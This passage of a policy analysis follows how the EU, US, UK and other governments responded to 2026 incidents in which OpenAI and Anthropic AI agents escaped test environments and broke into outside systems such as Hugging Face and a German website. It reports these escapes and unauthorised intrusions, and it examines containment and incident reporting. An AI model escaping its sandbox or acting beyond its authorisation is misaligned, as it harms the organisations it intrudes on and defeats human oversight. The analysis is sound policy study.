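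Anthropic's account also includes something close to passive loss of control, which attracted less attention. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic's staff did not discover it until late July. The logs existed, but nobody had reviewed them thoroughly enough. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

### The European Union's first use of its powers

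When Anthropic restricted Mythos, the Commission wanted to examine the model but could not yet require access. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. In June, Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had since offered ENISA access.

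The Commission's first substantial measure was an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, dated 7 July, 91 days after the Mythos announcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in the European Commission's (2026) announcement that Europe must "harness and focus existing capabilities, networks and the legal framework". The plan was about protecting computer systems against attack, so it adds nothing to the EU's score on loss of control.

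The July incidents drew a different response. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the two companies informed the Commission before they went public, and that officials were already considering whether to follow up formally. The Commission gained the power to do so on 2 August. By 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

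Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these requests covered copyright as well as cybersecurity and safety, so they were not purely a response to the incidents. The Commission would surely have sent some requests in its first weeks of enforcement anyway. The incidents probably affected what it asked and how urgently.

On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on what the European Commission calls "incidents of loss of control of models". The panel also discussed recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models do. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix. Experts who had spent years describing loss of control were now officially advising the regulator on it, which fits the sceptical view that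 the people involved matter more than how a strategy is framed.

The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the request covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, which concerns control as much as hacking.

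In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision might slip to January and that the European Commission was still studying the companies' replies. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

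In June, about 40 of the 140 staff in the office doing this work were working on AI safety, by Agence Europe's count, far fewer than the Code of Practice's drafters had called for. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office. ENISA has since helped the office, and by September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The article also raises the question of what would happen if the tests uncovered a serious problem.

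### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

In August, The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) reported Virkkunen's concern that AI could escape human control. By October she was confident that the AI Act, adopted two years earlier, was adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Many lawyers are less sure. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test.

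The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models that companies have not yet placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, collected several readings of what this means for the summer's incidents.

The reading most favourable to the companies is that the tests were ordinary development work, which the Act does not cover, because they were meant to be closed. But one can argue that a test takes place in real-world conditions as soon as the model is inside a real organisation's systems, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who led the review of experimental evidence on loss of control, rejects any reading that creates a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its test environment.

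The Commission's third argument is that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers that too uncertain. He wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the broad reading were correct.

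The exemption may apply to some of these models and not others. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol separately from a "pre-release" model, and Anthropic's incidents involved two named Claude models and an internal prototype. A company that was already selling a model when it ran the test can hardly claim that the model had not reached the market. The exemption protects prototypes better, which leaves a wider legal gap for models that are typically more capable and may be more dangerous.

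The gap follows from the Act's roots in product-safety law, which focuses on when a product goes on sale. A defective kettle in a factory laboratory hurts nobody outside, but an AI agent with internet access can. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was not testing them as a customer. Lagodinsky argues that the risk arises with "technological availability" and not with the public launch.

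There is also disagreement about what the AI Office could do if it won the argument. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. This somewhat understates its powers, because Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But Scannell is right that a restriction might not achieve much if the model remained available on the internet, and it would achieve even less against a model that was never for sale.

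### The United States: a task force, subpoenas and state laws

The American government was in a better position to act because both companies are based in the United States, but its initial response was unclear. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the FBI declined to comment to The National, which could not establish whether the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies had been notified.

By 3 August the Trump administration had finalised the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests for AI models, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*. This was only 13 days after the disclosure, so officials had almost certainly been preparing the tests beforehand. *AI Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, mentions a report that the White House might also consider an independent regulator for AI models.

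President Trump's own statements then shifted repeatedly. On 14 September, he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In November, he accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China, but told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

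One would expect a government that sees AI as a contest between nations to put a task force under an intelligence chief. The task force may help address loss of control, since intelligence agencies can obtain information that companies would not publish. But announcing it placed no duty on any developer, and critics of the security framing would expect its staff to look first for foreign adversaries.

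The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no special responsibility for AI, made the more forceful federal response. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

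The FTC is relying on its old power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff knew. This power is less suited to finding out whether the company can stop its own models. A developer that openly admitted to weak containment would not be deceiving anyone, so the FTC would have to show that the weakness itself was unfair to consumers. Still, a growth-centred government used consumer protection, which one would associate with a rights framing.

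In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill is the clearest attempt to replace existing instruments rather than extend them. It has not become law, so federal attention to loss of control stays at level 2.

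#### What the states had already done

Three states have gone further than the federal government:

| State | Main duties on large frontier developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California (Senate Bill 53) | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
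| Illinois (Senate Bill 315) | Undergo annual independent audits, from 2028 | January 2027 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit requirement. Each law creates binding duties, and California's explicitly covers loss of control, so California would score 4 if states were scored separately.

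The three measures show little about how well governments adapt, because all were in force or well advanced before the July incidents became public. They do show how much a law's reach depends on its definitions. As enacted in 2025, California's law treats loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, with a separate category for certain models that deceive their developers. The summer's break-ins injured nobody, so the law probably did not require developers to report them. Illinois's auditors might be more likely to catch such a problem if they checked how a developer tests its models as well as how it releases them.

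### A call for control from 20 countries

In September, at the UN General Assembly, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". NewsIreland.EU published the text in *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) on 22 September, 63 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation, and declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

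They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They propose that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach agreed capability thresholds.

The signatories' strategies have little in common. Canada and Germany belong to Antoine and Chalmers' ethics and regulation cluster, Australia and Denmark to the growth-oriented cluster, Estonia and Singapore to the one emphasizing economic aims and public services, and Finland and the United Arab Emirates to the one that says little about ethics or regulation. A shared framing therefore doesn't explain why these governments signed, and the same was true at Bletchley Park in 2023.

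Hosting a frontier developer seems to have made governments less likely to endorse the statement, even though these countries have the most direct reason to worry about escaping models. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were missing from the September list. Their governments may have been reluctant to endorse mandatory testing of their own companies. They may also have had diplomatic reasons or needed more time, since the statement was still open for endorsement. India, Japan and South Korea were missing too.

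Each signatory scores 1 on the attention scale for the call, because it names the problem but gives no government a duty or a budget. The call still goes further than Kenya's and Canada's own national strategies.

### Britain and the Asian governments

The United Kingdom already had the institution best suited to the problem, the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's disclosure cites the institute's tests, which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. OpenAI concluded from its incident that these abilities carry over to the real world. The institute had therefore helped to identify the danger in advance, but it had no legal power to inspect how a company contained its models.

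The regulator that responded publicly was the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law. On 3 August it told Reuters that it was monitoring developments closely and regularly engages with both companies. This is normal supervision rather than a new measure. The office could ask about personal information taken in a break-in, but the escape itself is outside its usual work.

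China, Japan, South Korea and India cannot fairly be compared on how quickly they responded. Their absence from an open list of signatures is not evidence that they did nothing, and this comparison is not based on a full search of their domestic measures, or of Britain's and Canada's. TC260's third framework and Japan's second plan both date from 2026 and deal with AI agents, but neither is necessarily a response to the incidents. The Japanese plan must have been largely written before OpenAI's disclosure.

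### Emergency plans

An emergency plan for loss of control has to work when a developer does not understand what its model is doing or know that anything is wrong. The incidents of 2026 were mild enough for companies to manage alone, so they are a useful rehearsal and show where official plans would have applied.

Private companies detected all of the incidents, and governments depended on what the companies told them. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on its own systems. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them.

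That information reached governments by different routes. The Commission heard from both companies before the public did, but the case of the German website shows the limits of relying on them. OpenAI's agents took over the site in the spring. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that the company had sent an incident report. The spokesperson would not say when it had arrived. The timing matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. In Britain, the AI minister's answer in March described no reporting channel for critical infrastructure.

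Governments also left it to the companies to stop the models, which worked because the companies were willing. If a developer hesitated, the AI Office would have to use procedures designed for legal cases. The regulation in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission appoints experts, gets access to a model, hears a company's written observations and lets the company see the file. These are sensible protections before a fine, but they would be very slow if a model were spreading across the internet.

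Few countries seem to have anything faster, judging by how rarely the World Internet Conference found working arrangements for suspending an AI system.

Existing plans look strongest on recovery, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats as central. The Cyber Solidarity Act strengthens the EU's capacity to detect, prepare for and respond to large-scale cyberattacks. Much of that would help the victims of an escaped agent just as it would help the victims of criminals, since hospitals, for example, need backups in either case. But cyber responders normally try to identify an attacker and cut off its access. If the attacker is a model running inside a respected company that doesn't know about the attack, as in Anthropic's case between April and July, responders may need to reach that company's engineers within hours and have the authority to tell them to shut the model down.

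China's emergency plan at least includes such an event in the national system. A joint exercise between an AI regulator, cyber responders and a developer would test these arrangements better than another document would. It would also count towards level 4 on the attention scale. None of the responses described here was such an exercise.

### Which framings proved adaptable?

The table lists the first dated responses to the July disclosures. Where a measure's date is unclear, the table gives the date of a news report. Each score applies only to the measure, not to everything the government does.

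| Government and measure | Days after 21 July | Level | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: voluntary cybersecurity tests finalised | 13 at most | 0 | New, but for cyber risk |
| EU: information requests under the AI Act | 36 at most | 4 | Stretched |
| 20 countries: call for control | 63 at most | 1 | New statement |
| US: Super Intelligence Force | 75 | At most 2 | New body |
| US: FTC subpoenas | By mid-October | At most 1 | Stretched |

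The American government responded fastest and the EU went furthest, but speed is a poor guide to the strength of a response. A government can look fast because it already had a measure nearly ready, and voluntary tests are quicker to arrange than compulsory requests. The ranking by speed also depends on which event the count starts from. The EU's cybersecurity plan came 91 days after the Mythos announcement on 7 April, while the American tests were final only by day 118. The American government may have taken smaller steps in between.

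The EU could compel answers about containment without passing a new law, and its officials openly described the incidents as loss of control. This supports the argument that a rights-centred government can extend its existing legal duties to new dangers. The EU adapted less well to a danger that appeared before any sale, and its law may not cover that stage. Timing also helped, because the Commission would have had rules but no power to enforce them if the same incidents had come to light a year earlier.

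The United States had revoked its reporting duty 18 months before it would have been most useful. If the duty had still been in force, the government could have begun with compulsory questions in July. Instead, the FTC had to approach the problem through consumer law. The American response was not negligible, but each part of it treated the incidents as a cyber threat, a matter of national strength or a possible deception of customers, rather than as a loss of control.

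This is some evidence that framing affects which instrument a government uses and what it calls the problem, but weaker evidence about how worried governments were. The United States also had a reason for restraint unrelated to how it wrote its strategy, since it had two of its most valuable companies to protect. The EU had much less to lose by questioning foreign companies.
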